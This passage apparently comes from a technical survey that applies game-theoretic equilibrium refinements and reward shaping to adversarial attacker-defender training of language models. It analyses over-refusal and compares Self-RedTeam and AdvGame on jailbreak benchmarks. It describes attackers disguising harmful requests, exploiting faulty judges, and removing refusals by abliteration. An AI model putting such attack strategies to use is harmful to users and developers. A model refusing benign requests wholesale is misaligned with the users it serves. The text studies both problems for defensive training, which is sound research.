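All three probabilities must now lie between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$. The defender answers the harmful prompt as rarely as allowed, so $p = \varepsilon$. The attacker still prefers the harmful prompt and sends the benign one as rarely as allowed, so $a = \varepsilon$. The benign prompt adds $h\varepsilon b$ to the defender's score, so when $h$ is positive the defender raises $b$ to $1-\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, $p$ goes to 0 and $b$ to 1, which gives the discriminating defender. If $h$ is 0, the term containing $b$ disappears, so the defender can choose any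 allowed $b$ in the perturbed game, and any $b$ from 0 to 1 can be the limit.

Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, from 1978, adds that worse mistakes must be much rarer than milder ones. If one strategy scores less than another, the player may use it at most $\varepsilon$ times as often. In zero-sum games, Eric van Damme connected this condition to an older procedure by Melvin Dresher, which is easier to carry out by hand. The procedure starts with all the strategies that secure the value of the game, then keeps those that guarantee the most if the opponent makes a mistake. This step is repeated with the mistakes that could still yield more, until the choice among the remaining strategies no longer affects the score.

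Suppose there are two benign prompts, and answering them is worth 0.2 and 0.5. The defenders that secure the game's value of 0 include the one that always refuses. If the attacker mistakenly sends a benign prompt, a defender can guarantee at most 0.2, and only by averaging at least 0.2 on each benign prompt. Dresher's procedure keeps only the defenders that do this, which eliminates the always-refuse defender. The prompt worth 0.2 can yield no more, so the next round keeps only defenders that also earn the full 0.5 on the other. This leaves only the discriminating defender, which refuses harmful prompts and answers both benign ones. With 20 benign prompts, the same steps would reduce the roughly one million defenders that always answer or always refuse each prompt to one. Under a safety-only reward, the procedure stops after its first step because no defender can score above 0 on any prompt.

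### Whose mistakes count

In a game with several decisions, trembles (small chances of a mistake) can apply to a player's whole plan or separately to each decision. Selten's extensive-form perfect equilibrium applies them separately to each decision, so a player must allow for its own future mistakes as well as its opponent's, which can favour refusal.

In *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Ganzfried (2026) gives an example in which a player can leave with a payoff of 1, or go on and choose between a good move worth 1 and a bad move worth 0. A player that never makes mistakes is indifferent between leaving and going on. A player that might choose the bad move by mistake expects slightly less than 1 from going on, so it leaves. Ganzfried uses the example to show that allowing for trembles (small chances of a mistake) separately at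 each decision can rule out an equilibrium that remains possible when the trembles are over whole plans.

Subtracting 1 from every payoff turns this into a safety game. Leaving corresponds to refusing at the start of a benign conversation, which is worth 0. Going on corresponds to helping, which is worth 0 if the defender stays careful and −1 if it later slips into something harmful. Under a safety-only reward, a defender that accounts for its own possible slips strictly prefers to refuse, so the refinement rules out the equilibrium in which it helps and leaves only the one in which it refuses. Something similar could happen within a single reply, since a language model chooses each token separately and a long answer may offer more chances to slip than a one-line refusal.

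Van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium avoids this effect. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, describe each player as putting an infinitesimal weight on the other players' strategies "but not her own". Helping and refusing then tie again in the safety version of Ganzfried's example. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014) notes that an equilibrium can satisfy either quasi-perfection or Selten's extensive-form perfection without satisfying the other. Farina and Sandholm report a consensus that quasi-perfection is the better refinement, partly because it never prescribes a weakly dominated strategy, whereas extensive-form perfection sometimes does.

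Farina and Sandholm's refinement, the one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium, assumes that only one player makes mistakes. They had in mind a poker program facing fallible people. In safety training, the result depends on which player is fallible. If the attacker is, it occasionally sends the benign prompt, and the defender's best response is to answer. If the defender is, the attacker always sends the harmful prompt, because only then can it gain from a mistake. The defender's reply to the benign prompt then never affects the score, so the refinement doesn't rule out always refusing, even when benign answers earn a reward.

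The table gives the fate of the always-refuse defender in the two-prompt game.

| Refinement | Whose mistakes it allows for | If a benign answer scores 0.5 | Under a safety-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weakly dominated strategies | Nobody's | Removed | Stays |
| Subgame-perfect | Nobody's | Removed | Stays |
| Trembling-hand perfect | Both players' | Removed | Stays |
| Proper | Both players', costly ones being much rarer | Removed | Stays |
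| Quasi-perfect | The opponent's, but not one's own later ones | Removed | Stays |
| One-sided quasi-perfect | The attacker's | Removed | Stays |
| One-sided quasi-perfect | The defender's | Stays | Stays |

Farina and Sandholm warn against using the one-sided version outside zero-sum games, where a player may threaten a move that would hurt both sides. The one-sided condition can fail to rule out such a threat. Their warning is relevant to several published training systems, which add rewards that do not cancel between attacker and defender.

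### When the words don't reveal the intent

In the two-prompt game, the defender can tell from the wording whether a prompt is harmful, but in practice it often can't. A message asking how to get into a phone without the passcode could come from the owner or from a thief. Suppose answering the owner scores $h$, answering the thief scores −1, and refusing scores 0. The defender can't tell the two senders apart, so it must treat them alike.

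The player replying to the phone message cannot tell apart several possible situations, which together form an information set. No subgame starts there, because a subgame has to begin where the player to move knows what has happened. Subgame perfection therefore adds no separate condition on the reply. Farina and Sandholm point out that subgame perfection generally refines little in games with hidden information, because such games have few subgames.

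Whether answering pays depends on the mix of senders. If a share $q$ of them are thieves, the average score for answering is

$$(1-q)\,h - q = h - q\,(1+h)$$

Refusing scores 0, so answering is better exactly when

$$q < \frac{h}{1+h}$$

With $h = 0.5$, the defender should answer if fewer than a third of the senders are thieves. With $h = 1$ the limit is one half, and with $h = 0.1$ it is one in eleven. Under a safety-only reward, $h$ is 0, so answering never does better than refusing, even if every sender owns the phone.

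In some games chance determines $q$. *MAGIC* trains on equal numbers of harmful and benign seeds, so if its attacker rewrote a harmful seed and a benign seed into the same message equally often, half of those messages would have a harmful origin. Under the simple scoring above, answering would then do no better than refusing for any $h$ up to 1. The attacker would have a reason to merge the seeds this way, because the defender would lose the points it could earn on a benign request it recognised.

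If the attacker decides whether to play the owner or the thief, as with the question about the burglar alarm, the defender can secure the game's value of 0 only by refusing. No refinement can rule out refusing here, because a refinement only narrows the set of Nash equilibria, and the defender refuses the message in all of them.

Assumptions about mistakes matter if the attacker can do better with a different prompt. Suppose another prompt lowers the defender's payoff by 0.2 whatever it replies, perhaps because the judge is faulty. The value of the game falls to −0.2. The defender can now answer the phone message up to one time in five, because a thief who sends it still gains no more than 0.2. If the defender answers less often than that, sending the message is a mistake for the attacker in either role, and the defender's best reply depends on which mistake is more common. With $h = 0.5$,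 the perturbed equilibria converge to one in which the defender answers one time in five if thieves make up less than a third of the assumed mistakes, and never answers if they make up more.

The definition of trembling-hand perfection does not fix this proportion. *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games* (2020) states that an equilibrium qualifies if it is a limit for at least one sequence of perturbed games, so both of these defenders qualify. Proper equilibrium, however, selects refusing. Whenever the defender sometimes answers, the attacker does better by playing the thief than by playing the owner. Proper equilibrium therefore requires the attacker to play the owner by mistake far less often than the thief, so $q$ approaches 1 and the defender refuses. A strong refinement can thus produce over-refusal, even though answering the owner earns a reward.

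### Are ordinary users the attacker's mistakes?

Refinements that use trembles give the defender a reason to answer benign prompts by treating them as mistakes by a player trying to cause harm, although most people who send benign prompts have no such aim. This assumption makes no difference when the defender can tell harmful and benign prompts apart, because any positive probability of receiving a benign prompt makes it worth answering. It can change the reply when harmful and benign prompts share the same wording. For example, under proper equilibrium, thieves make up the overwhelming majority of those who ask about locked phones, because a thief has more to gain from asking, whereas in reality nearly everyone who asks may own the phone.

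A more natural model would let chance draw the sender's aim from a distribution that the developer could estimate from real traffic. La Malfa and colleagues consider such a model, which they call Bayesian, in an appendix to *Reflections and Fragments*. They base their main analysis on the worst case because a defender that never fails for any malicious aim also never fails under any distribution of malicious aims. In the Bayesian model, when senders are hard to tell apart and $q$ is below the threshold, the defender answers everyone who sends the message, so some thieves get help. The estimate may also go out of date, because thieves who learn that a wording works will use it more, which raises $q$.

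An advantage of trembles over the Bayesian model is that the defender never gives up any guaranteed safety score for usefulness, because the probability of a mistake vanishes in the limit. The defender first secures the value of the game, then uses any remaining freedom to do well on the other prompts. A developer who puts safety strictly ahead of helpfulness might want this order of priorities.

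A language model may be unable to follow such an order, even when every prompt is worded differently. In the theory, a defender can set its reply to each prompt independently. In a neural network, training on one prompt also changes the replies to similar ones, so learning to answer a benign question about locks may make the model slightly more willing to answer a burglar's. How often each kind of prompt appears then affects the result, and a benign prompt with a vanishing probability may have no practical influence.

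### Computing a refined equilibrium

Miltersen and Sørensen (2007) show that when the players in a zero-sum game can see everything that has happened, backward induction finds a refined equilibrium, specifically a proper one, in time proportional to the game's size. The method picks the best action at each of the last decisions, then works back to the beginning. In the two-prompt game, this means choosing the best reply to each prompt and then the attacker's best prompt.

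For games with hidden information, Miltersen and Sørensen solve a sequence of linear programs, which are problems of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the game if players never forget what they knew. Ganzfried lists polynomial-time results for eight refinements in two-player zero-sum games, including quasi-perfect, one-sided and extensive-form perfect equilibria, and adds a ninth result for the version of properness that ranks mistakes at each decision.

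A refined equilibrium is hard to compute in practice because it is a limit. A program can solve the perturbed game for one small $\varepsilon$, but the solution may change when $\varepsilon$ gets smaller still, and very small numbers cause rounding errors. In 2018, Farina, Gatti and Sandholm published an algorithm that avoids this difficulty, which Farina's lecture notes and the later paper on one-sided equilibria explain. The algorithm solves the linear program for some $\varepsilon$ and records the solution's basis, the set of variables that determines it. It then checks whether that basis would remain optimal as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. If so, it computes the limit exactly; otherwise, it reduces $\varepsilon$ and tries again.

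With this algorithm, Farina and Sandholm computed refined strategies for several card and dice games. The largest game, with about 21.6 million endings, was the final betting round of a hand from the match in which the program Libratus beat top poker professionals. Computing the one-sided strategies took about 20 minutes for one player and 10 for the other. Numerical instability prevented them from finding an ordinary quasi-perfect strategy for one of the players and an extensive-form perfect strategy for either. Safety games are far larger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a model can write ten billion two-token replies, so no algorithm that needs a full list of outcomes can handle even very short conversations.

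Farina and Sandholm also tested whether refinement helped against imperfect opponents. Their one-sided strategies usually scored higher than the equilibrium strategies returned by two commercial solvers, but in Liar's Dice a solver sometimes happened to find a strategy that better exploited the opponent's particular errors. A method that looks for any Nash equilibrium can find a good one by luck, and the same is true of safety training.

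Learning algorithms, which improve strategies step by step, scale better than linear programs. *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (Bernasconi, Marchesi and Trovò, 2022) presents one that provably converges to an extensive-form perfect equilibrium. It changes the game's payoffs in two ways. A perturbation keeps every action's probability above a small minimum, and a regularisation term gives the modified game a unique equilibrium. The algorithm follows that equilibrium while both changes shrink, with the regularisation shrinking faster. The paper measures regret, which is how much a player could have gained by acting differently. In poker-like games, the algorithm's average regret over all decision points, including those that equilibrium play never reaches, was orders of magnitude lower than that of standard equilibrium-finding algorithms.

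Bernasconi and colleagues still update strategies by visiting the whole game tree, which isn't possible when the actions are pieces of text. Their experiments, like those of Farina and Sandholm, use conventional games rather than language models. *MAGIC* aims at a refined equilibrium for a language model, but it trains by alternating reinforcement learning and uses none of these algorithms. Earlier learning methods that Bernasconi and colleagues review kept the tremble at a fixed size instead of shrinking it to zero, so they guarantee only an approximate refinement. A fixed tremble is easier to imitate in safety training, for example by reserving a fixed share of training prompts for benign requests. The defender would then see benign requests regularly, but it would benefit from answering them only if the reward scored an answer above a refusal.

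## Can reward shaping remove the always-refuse equilibrium?

Self-RedTeam includes benign prompts in the defender's training and gives it a higher reward for answering them than for refusing. Under this reward, always refusing is no longer part of any equilibrium as long as the defender can tell harmful from benign prompts. When it can't, refusing may again be the best reply.

### The reward, term by term

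The zero-sum core of the reward has two terms. The harm term gives the defender $+a$ if the judge labels the reply harmless and $-a$ if it labels the reply harmful. The refusal term gives the defender $+b$ for refusing a harmful prompt or not refusing a benign one, and $-b$ otherwise. The attacker receives the negative of both terms.

The extra reward terms for format and for faithfulness to the seed's intent are not zero-sum. The faithfulness term rewards the attacker if the judge gives the rewritten prompt the same label as the seed and penalizes it if the label changes. Liu and colleagues use "reward shaping" only for these two terms. The refusal term, the one aimed at over-refusal, is also reward shaping in the wider sense of adding rewards to steer a learner.

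A quarter of the 26,000 seeds are benign prompts that go to the defender unchanged, and another quarter are benign prompts for the attacker to rewrite. The defender therefore sees a benign prompt in at least a quarter of rounds, whatever the attacker does. The faithfulness term rewards the attacker for keeping the second quarter benign, and the refusal term gives it an incentive to make those prompts look alarming.

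### Why always refusing drops out

With $a = b = 1$, as in the earlier comparison of rewards, a refusal scores 2 on a harmful prompt and 0 on a benign one, while a full answer scores −2 on a harmful prompt and 2 on a benign one. If half the prompts are harmful, the discriminating defender averages 2, the always-refuse defender averages 1, and a defender that always answers averages 0.

An attacker that could choose its prompts freely would limit the always-refuse defender to a score of 0 by sending only benign ones. The discriminating defender scores 2 on every prompt, which is the maximum, so the value of the game is 2. An equilibrium defender must guarantee that score, which rules out always refusing. It also rules out any defender that sometimes over-refuses or gives a harmful answer on even one prompt, including an off-path one, because its average score on that prompt would be below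 2. One example is the defender that gives dangerous advice about painkillers one time in three.

In the original two-prompt game, a bonus of 0.5 for answering the benign prompt did not remove the always-refuse equilibrium, but a penalty of 0.5 for refusing that prompt would have.

| Reward | Harmful: refuse | Harmful: answer | Benign: refuse | Benign: answer | Value of the game | Guaranteed by always refusing |
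|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for benign answers | 0 | −1 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty for benign refusals | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Self-RedTeam core, $a = b = 1$ | +2 | −2 | 0 | +2 | 2 | 0 |

The bonus and the penalty both make answering a benign prompt score 0.5 more than refusing it, but they give the attacker different incentives. Under the bonus, the attacker avoids benign prompts, so over-refusal doesn't lower the defender's score. Under the penalty, the attacker loses nothing by sending a benign prompt to a defender that refuses only harmful ones, and gains points if the defender over-refuses. Self-RedTeam's reward works like the penalty because the defender's best reply scores the same on both kinds of prompt, so the attacker has no reason to avoid benign ones.

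The benign seeds that skip the attacker give some extra protection against the always-refuse equilibrium. Even under the bonus, a defender that refused them would lose 0.5 in a quarter of rounds, or 0.125 per round on average. But it could learn to answer these seeds and still refuse benign ones that the attacker had disguised.

All of this depends on the judge's labels. If the judge labels a prompt benign, a harmful reply scores $-a + b$. When $a = b$, that is 0, the same as a refusal. If the attacker found a prompt that the judge labels benign, but for which it labels every reply except a refusal harmful, no reply could score above 0. The value of the game would fall to 0, and always refusing would be an equilibrium strategy again. In practice, the defender could usually avoid this with a harmless, evasive reply, which scores the full 2 if the judge doesn't count it as a refusal. Making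 $b$ larger than $a$ would be a risky fix, because a harmful reply to such a prompt would then score more than a refusal.

### When the defender cannot tell prompts apart

Suppose the defender receives a group of prompts that all look alike to it, and a share $q$ of them are harmful. Its average scores for refusing and for answering are

$$\text{refuse: } q(a+b) + (1-q)(a-b) = a - b\,(1-2q)$$

$$\text{answer: } -q(a+b) + (1-q)(a+b) = (a+b)(1-2q)$$

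Refusing is the better of the two when

$$q > \frac{b}{a+2b}$$

With equal terms, the earlier threshold $h/(1+h)$, where $h = b/(a+b)$, is one third. Raising $b$ moves the threshold toward one half, but it always stays below that. So if the attacker could blur all the prompts in a balanced mix, refusing would beat answering whatever the size of the refusal term. With both terms equal to 1, refusing would average 1 and answering 0. The attacker would gain from the blurring, because a defender that could tell the prompts apart would average 2.

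A different mix of seeds could change the defender's choice. If only a fifth of the blurred prompts were harmful, answering would average 1.2 and refusing 0.4, so the defender would answer them all, including the harmful ones.

There is often a third option, a reply that is harmless whoever asked but isn't a refusal. Someone who wants to get into a locked phone could be sent to the manufacturer's support page. Such a reply scores $a+b$ on a benign prompt and $a-b$ on a harmful one, an average of $a + b(1-2q)$. It beats a full answer if any of the prompts are harmful. It beats a refusal when fewer than half are harmful, and ties with it when exactly half are. The reward therefore favours evasive replies over a wide range of ambiguous prompts, even though the phone's owner might find them little better than a refusal.

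The attacker could create such ambiguity by rewriting a harmful and a benign seed into two prompts that the judge can tell apart but the defender can't. Giving both seeds exactly the same wording would not be enough, because the judge labels the rewritten prompt and not the seed. Both copies would normally get the same label, and a defender that could predict that label would still earn 2. The attacker would also lose the faithfulness reward on one of the two seeds. When an owner and a thief send the same words, the reward doesn't distinguish between them, and the defender learns to treat both according to the judge's label.

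### Shaping that leaves the equilibria alone

Reinforcement learning has a well-developed theory of reward shaping, most of it about how to avoid unwanted changes in the learner's final behavior. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles. Its trainers rewarded it for moving toward a goal but did not penalize it for moving away, so it could keep earning reward by circling.

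Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards without this effect. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state $s$ the learner can be in. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. If $\gamma$ is 1, a bicycle that gains 5 points by approaching the goal loses the same 5 by going back, and a full circle earns nothing. Over a whole episode the intermediate potentials cancel, so the extra reward doesn't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of addition can make a worse policy look best in some environments, apart from harmless changes such as multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

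*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the result to several learners. If the other players' strategies are fixed, shaping changes a player's total reward by an amount that doesn't depend on what the player does, so the player's best responses stay the same, and so do the Nash equilibria. Shaping can still change which equilibrium the players reach, because it affects what they try while learning.

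They demonstrated this with a small cooperative game. One agent first chooses between a safe branch worth 9 and a risky branch. On the risky branch, both agents choose one of two actions, and the pair earns 10 if the actions match and −10 if they don't. Taking the safe branch is an equilibrium, and so is matching on either action. Devlin and Kudenko ran each version of the game 100 times:

| Extra reward | Outcome |
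|---|---|
| None | Agents learned to match in 72% of cases |
| Potentials that favour matching | Agents learned to match in 100% |
| Potentials that favour mismatching | Agents never learned to match and took the safe branch |
| Rewards for mismatching, not based on potentials | Agents learned to mismatch |

Badly chosen potentials could not make mismatching an equilibrium, but they pushed the agents into the safe but inferior equilibrium. Rewards that were not based on potentials changed the equilibria. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) that any shaping function that is not potential-based may change the equilibria of some game.

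*Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) uses the effect of shaping on learning to select an equilibrium. An incentive designer searches for potentials that lead the players to the equilibrium with the highest welfare, rather than fixing the potentials in advance. This doesn't change the set of equilibria. The method seems ideal for safety training, where a useful equilibrium often exists already and the difficulty is reaching it.

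### What remains in a single turn

The method has little to work with when the defender replies only once. Its episode starts with a prompt $x$ and ends with its reply. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what shaping adds to an episode of $N$ steps:

$$\gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The learner doesn't control the starting state $s_0$, but its actions affect the final state $s_N$, so Grześ requires the final potential to be zero. Otherwise a learner may choose an ending worth 0 over one worth 100 because the designer gave the first a potential of 1,000 and the second only 10. In Devlin and Kudenko's cooperative game, a large enough potential on the mismatched state creates a new equilibrium if the episode ends there.

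The defender's shaping term reduces to $-\Phi(x)$, which is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it can't change the reward gap between answering and refusing. To favour answering, the designer would have to give different potentials to episodes that end in an answer and episodes that end in a refusal, which Grześ's condition forbids. Self-RedTeam's refusal term does this, and it can remove the always-refuse equilibrium because it isn't the kind of shaping that preserves equilibria.

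Potential-based shaping also loses most of its influence on learning when the defender gives only one reply. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for certain learners, such shaping has the same effect as changing the starting estimates of how good each action is. The estimates for all actions in a state rise by the same amount. In a long game, this can draw a learner toward states that look promising, but here the defender has no later state to move toward. Self-RedTeam's algorithm doesn't keep such estimates. A bonus that depends only on the prompt would make its updates noisier without changing their average direction.

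A per-prompt adjustment can still matter because the attacker chooses the prompt. The penalty in the earlier table gives the same rewards as the bonus, except that both replies to the benign prompt score 0.5 less. For the defender, this difference is potential-based shaping and doesn't change its best responses. But in a zero-sum game the attacker gains the 0.5 that the defender loses, so it has a reason to send benign prompts, and always refusing stops being an equilibrium strategy. If the designer subtracted the 0.5 from the defender's score and left the attacker's alone, neither player's best responses would change, and always refusing would remain an equilibrium strategy. *ARMS* (2026) states the general rule that replacing rewards while keeping every player's best responses also keeps the set of Nash equilibria.

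### Penalties in place of constraints

Liu and colleagues treat the format and faithfulness terms as stand-ins for constraints on the players. For example, the attacker must remain able to produce benign prompts, and the defender must not refuse them. Since nobody can impose exact constraints on a neural network, training penalises violations with weight $\lambda$. They argue that the penalised game matches the constrained one as $\lambda$ goes to infinity, and that a large finite $\lambda$ gives a bounded error.

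Whether a finite penalty works like a constraint depends on what a player can gain by breaking it. Suppose an attacker has a benign seed, and the defender correctly answers or refuses every prompt except one harmful prompt, which it answers. Let $c$ be the size of the faithfulness term. The attacker scores $-(a+b) + c$ if it stays faithful to the seed and $(a+b) - c$ if it sends the harmful prompt instead, so it gains by being unfaithful whenever $c$ is less than $a+b$. With all three terms equal to 1, the attacker would stop sending benign prompts as soon as it found the weakness, and the defender would get less practice answering them. Liu and colleagues saw something similar when they trained an attacker against a fixed defender and the attacker's faithfulness fell to about 60%.

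The defender has no separate penalty for over-refusal, despite the supposed constraint against it. Its only penalty outside the core is for format, so only the refusal term penalizes over-refusal. A small error in payoff can also correspond to a lot of over-refusal. If one type of benign prompt appears in 1% of rounds, refusing it every time lowers the defender's payoff by only 0.02 points per round when $a = b = 1$.

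The safety theorem doesn't apply directly to this payoff either, because it assumes that every unsafe reply scores −1, whereas here an unsafe reply to a prompt labelled benign scores $b - a$. The conclusion still holds if the best reply to every prompt scores the same and the judge labels correctly, but proving this requires the separate argument given above. Liu and colleagues argue that the penalties are strong enough because the defender's replies became almost 100% harmless in training, but the replies of a defender that always refuses would also be harmless.

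### Results across five models

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and an "abliterated" copy of that Llama with its refusal behaviour removed. The full method adds supervised training on 30,000 examples of the model's own answers, filtered to exclude harmful content and wrong refusals.

Three of their benchmarks are most relevant to refusal. The adversarial part of WildJailbreak contains both harmful requests disguised with tactics taken from real conversations and harmless requests worded to look like attacks. XSTest has 250 handwritten prompts that sound unsafe but are not. AlpacaEval 2 measures general usefulness by how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to those of a stronger reference model, after correcting for length. The table gives percentages before and after training.

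| Model | Harmful replies to disguised harmful prompts | Compliance with disguised benign prompts | Compliance on XSTest | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6 → 53.9 | 99.2 → 96.6 | 87.2 → 89.0 | 21.1 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 94.8 → 96.0 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 99.2 → 96.9 | 95.6 → 96.3 | 36.9 → 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 | 92.4 → 94.9 | 24.7 → 21.4 |
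| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 99.1 → 24.0 | 99.2 → 80.6 | 98.8 → 92.0 | 19.7 → 16.3 |

None of the models came close to refusing everything. Four of the five over-refused slightly less on XSTest than before. All five over-refused more on disguised benign prompts. The two Llama models, which had the largest drops in harmful replies, also lost the most compliance. The training seeds came from the plain part of WildJailbreak, so those tests are related to the training data. HarmBench is more independent because its adversarial test uses 1,500 attacks that other researchers had generated against 22 other models. The attack success rate there fell by between 33% and 66% relative to each model's starting rate.

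### Hidden reasoning and over-refusal

Compliance fell much further when the Llama models trained without the private reasoning passage. The table shows the percentages of harmful replies and benign compliance on the disguised prompts.

| Training | Llama: harmful replies | Llama: benign compliance | Abliterated: harmful replies | Abliterated: benign compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no reasoning | 2.4 | 52.8 | 6.2 | 47.0 |
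| Self-play with reasoning | 14.0 | 85.2 | 53.6 | 91.8 |
| Self-play with reasoning and supervised training | 21.4 | 93.6 | 24.0 | 80.6 |
| Defender alone on fixed prompts | 34.5 | 95.2 | 69.5 | 94.4 |

Liu and colleagues compare the 52.8% with the full method's 93.6% and attribute the recovery to hidden reasoning, but the full method also includes supervised training. Reasoning alone brought the ordinary Llama to 85.2%, which is most of the difference.

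A model can comply with more prompts without getting better at telling harmful ones from benign ones. Subtracting the rate of harmful replies from the rate of benign compliance gives a rough measure of how well it separates the two. Reasoning raised this difference from 50 to 71 points for the ordinary Llama. For the abliterated Llama, the difference fell slightly, from 41 to 38, so reasoning mainly made that model more willing to answer. Supervised training then raised its difference to 57.

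The Llama model trained without reasoning still complied with 98.5% of XSTest prompts. It refused harmless requests mainly when they resembled attacks, which fits the calculation for prompts that the defender can't tell apart. The Qwen models refused fewer disguised benign prompts, complying with 89% to 95% of them without reasoning or supervised training.

Training against a live attacker also made the defenders more cautious than training on fixed prompts. In all five models, self-play with reasoning but no supervised training led to fewer harmful replies to disguised harmful prompts, but also less compliance with disguised benign ones. An attacker that gains from making the two kinds of prompt hard to tell apart would have this effect, but self-play also gave the defender 50% more training samples, which may also have contributed.

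Latent adversarial training shows the opposite pattern. It cut the ordinary Llama's compliance on XSTest to 0.4%, but the same model still complied with 82.4% of the disguised benign prompts in WildJailbreak. The model would have looked useless if tested only on XSTest and only moderately cautious if tested only on WildJailbreak. The drop on XSTest also varied between models, with Qwen2.5 7B falling from 94.8% to 55.2%. In the same comparison, Self-RedTeam left Llama at 94.8% and Qwen at 96.4%.

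The methods differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the refusal term. Self-RedTeam's ablations vary the reasoning, the supervised training and the presence of a live attacker, but not the refusal term or the share of benign seeds. The models also complied with at least 98% of the disguised benign prompts before training, and the KL penalty discouraged large changes from that starting point. Training the same models with the refusal term set to zero would show how much of their remaining helpfulness came from that term.

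## Should helpfulness be a separate objective?

Self-RedTeam combines harm and over-refusal in one score, and the attacker's reward is the negative of that score. There are at least two ways to separate harm from over-refusal. AdvGame gives the attacker its own objective, so the two players' rewards no longer sum to zero. La Malfa and colleagues first require safety, then look for the most helpful defender among those that never fail.

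### Rewarding the attacker for the right failure

AdvGame's attacker, like Self-RedTeam's, rewrites harmful and benign requests without changing their intent. On harmful requests, the judge scores the defender's deflection from 0 to 10. Unreadable replies and direct answers get 0 to 2, plain refusals get 3 to 5, and replies that redirect the user to safe, related information get 8 to 10. The table compares two ways of rewarding the attacker. The defender's scores follow this rubric, and the compliance scores in the last column are illustrative.

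| Reply to a harmful request | Defender: deflection | Attacker: deflection negated | Attacker in AdvGame: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain refusal | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Safe, informative redirection | 9 | −9 | 1 |

If the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, the attacker gains as much from making the defender produce gibberish as from getting a harmful answer. Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy, so training ends far from an equilibrium and the defender is not robust. They instead reward the attacker when the defender complies with harmful requests or deflects benign ones, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

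This argument is about training, not equilibria. Gibberish loses the defender points, so a defender at a zero-sum equilibrium would not produce it where the attacker could gain from it. The argument also depends on the judge. Suppose Self-RedTeam's judge labels gibberish as harmless and not a refusal. With both reward terms equal to 1, the defender scores 0 for gibberish on a harmful prompt and −2 for a harmful answer, so the attacker still does better when the defender gives a harmful answer. On a benign prompt, gibberish would earn the defender full marks, which is a different weakness.

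AdvGame would still rule out always refusing if the attacker's reward were the defender's score negated. Against a given attacker, the defender's best replies depend only on its own reward. A redirection scores higher than a refusal on harmful requests, and an answer scores higher than a refusal on benign ones. The defender keeps receiving both kinds of request because the attacker does not choose the seeds.

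### Judging replies in pairs

Paulus and colleagues also have the judge compare replies, because language models are better at picking the better of two replies than at scoring one accurately. For each seed, the attacker writes two prompts, and the defender replies twice to each prompt that keeps the seed's intent. The judge picks the better reply to each prompt, then compares the two winning replies by the attacker's criterion to decide which prompt was better. Because this comparison uses only the winning replies, the attacker is trained against a slightly improved defender. A prompt that strays from the seed's intent always loses to one that doesn't.

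The main version learns from these choices by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes winners more likely and losers less likely relative to the reference model. It assumes that reply $y$ beats reply $y'$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(y)-R(y'))}}$$

where $R$ is an underlying reward that nobody has to write down. A reply whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time. Only differences in reward matter, so there is no fixed zero to separate safe replies from unsafe ones, as there is in the safety theorem of Liu and colleagues.

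During training, the prompts and replies come from a running average of each model's recent weights instead of its latest weights. The averaged models are also the final product.

### Results on Qwen and Llama

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, with separate weights for attacker and defender. The Llama attacker started from an abliterated copy, because the ordinary model refused to write attacks. The seeds were the plain harmful and benign requests in WildJailbreak, and GPT-4o judged harm in the final tests. "Do Anything Now" prompts are collected from the internet and designed to talk a model out of its rules. Arena-Hard measures general usefulness by having a judge compare answers. All figures are percentages.

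| Test | Qwen: original | Qwen: Self-RedTeam | Qwen: AdvGame | Llama: original | Llama: Self-RedTeam | Llama: AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| Attack success, Do Anything Now | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| Benign compliance, WildJailbreak | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
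| Benign compliance, XSTest | 82.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 88.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

On Qwen, AdvGame cut attack success sharply and reduced compliance slightly. On Llama, compliance with benign WildJailbreak prompts fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, although compliance on XSTest rose. The Llama defender had evidently learned to refuse prompts structured like jailbreaks more than prompts containing alarming words.

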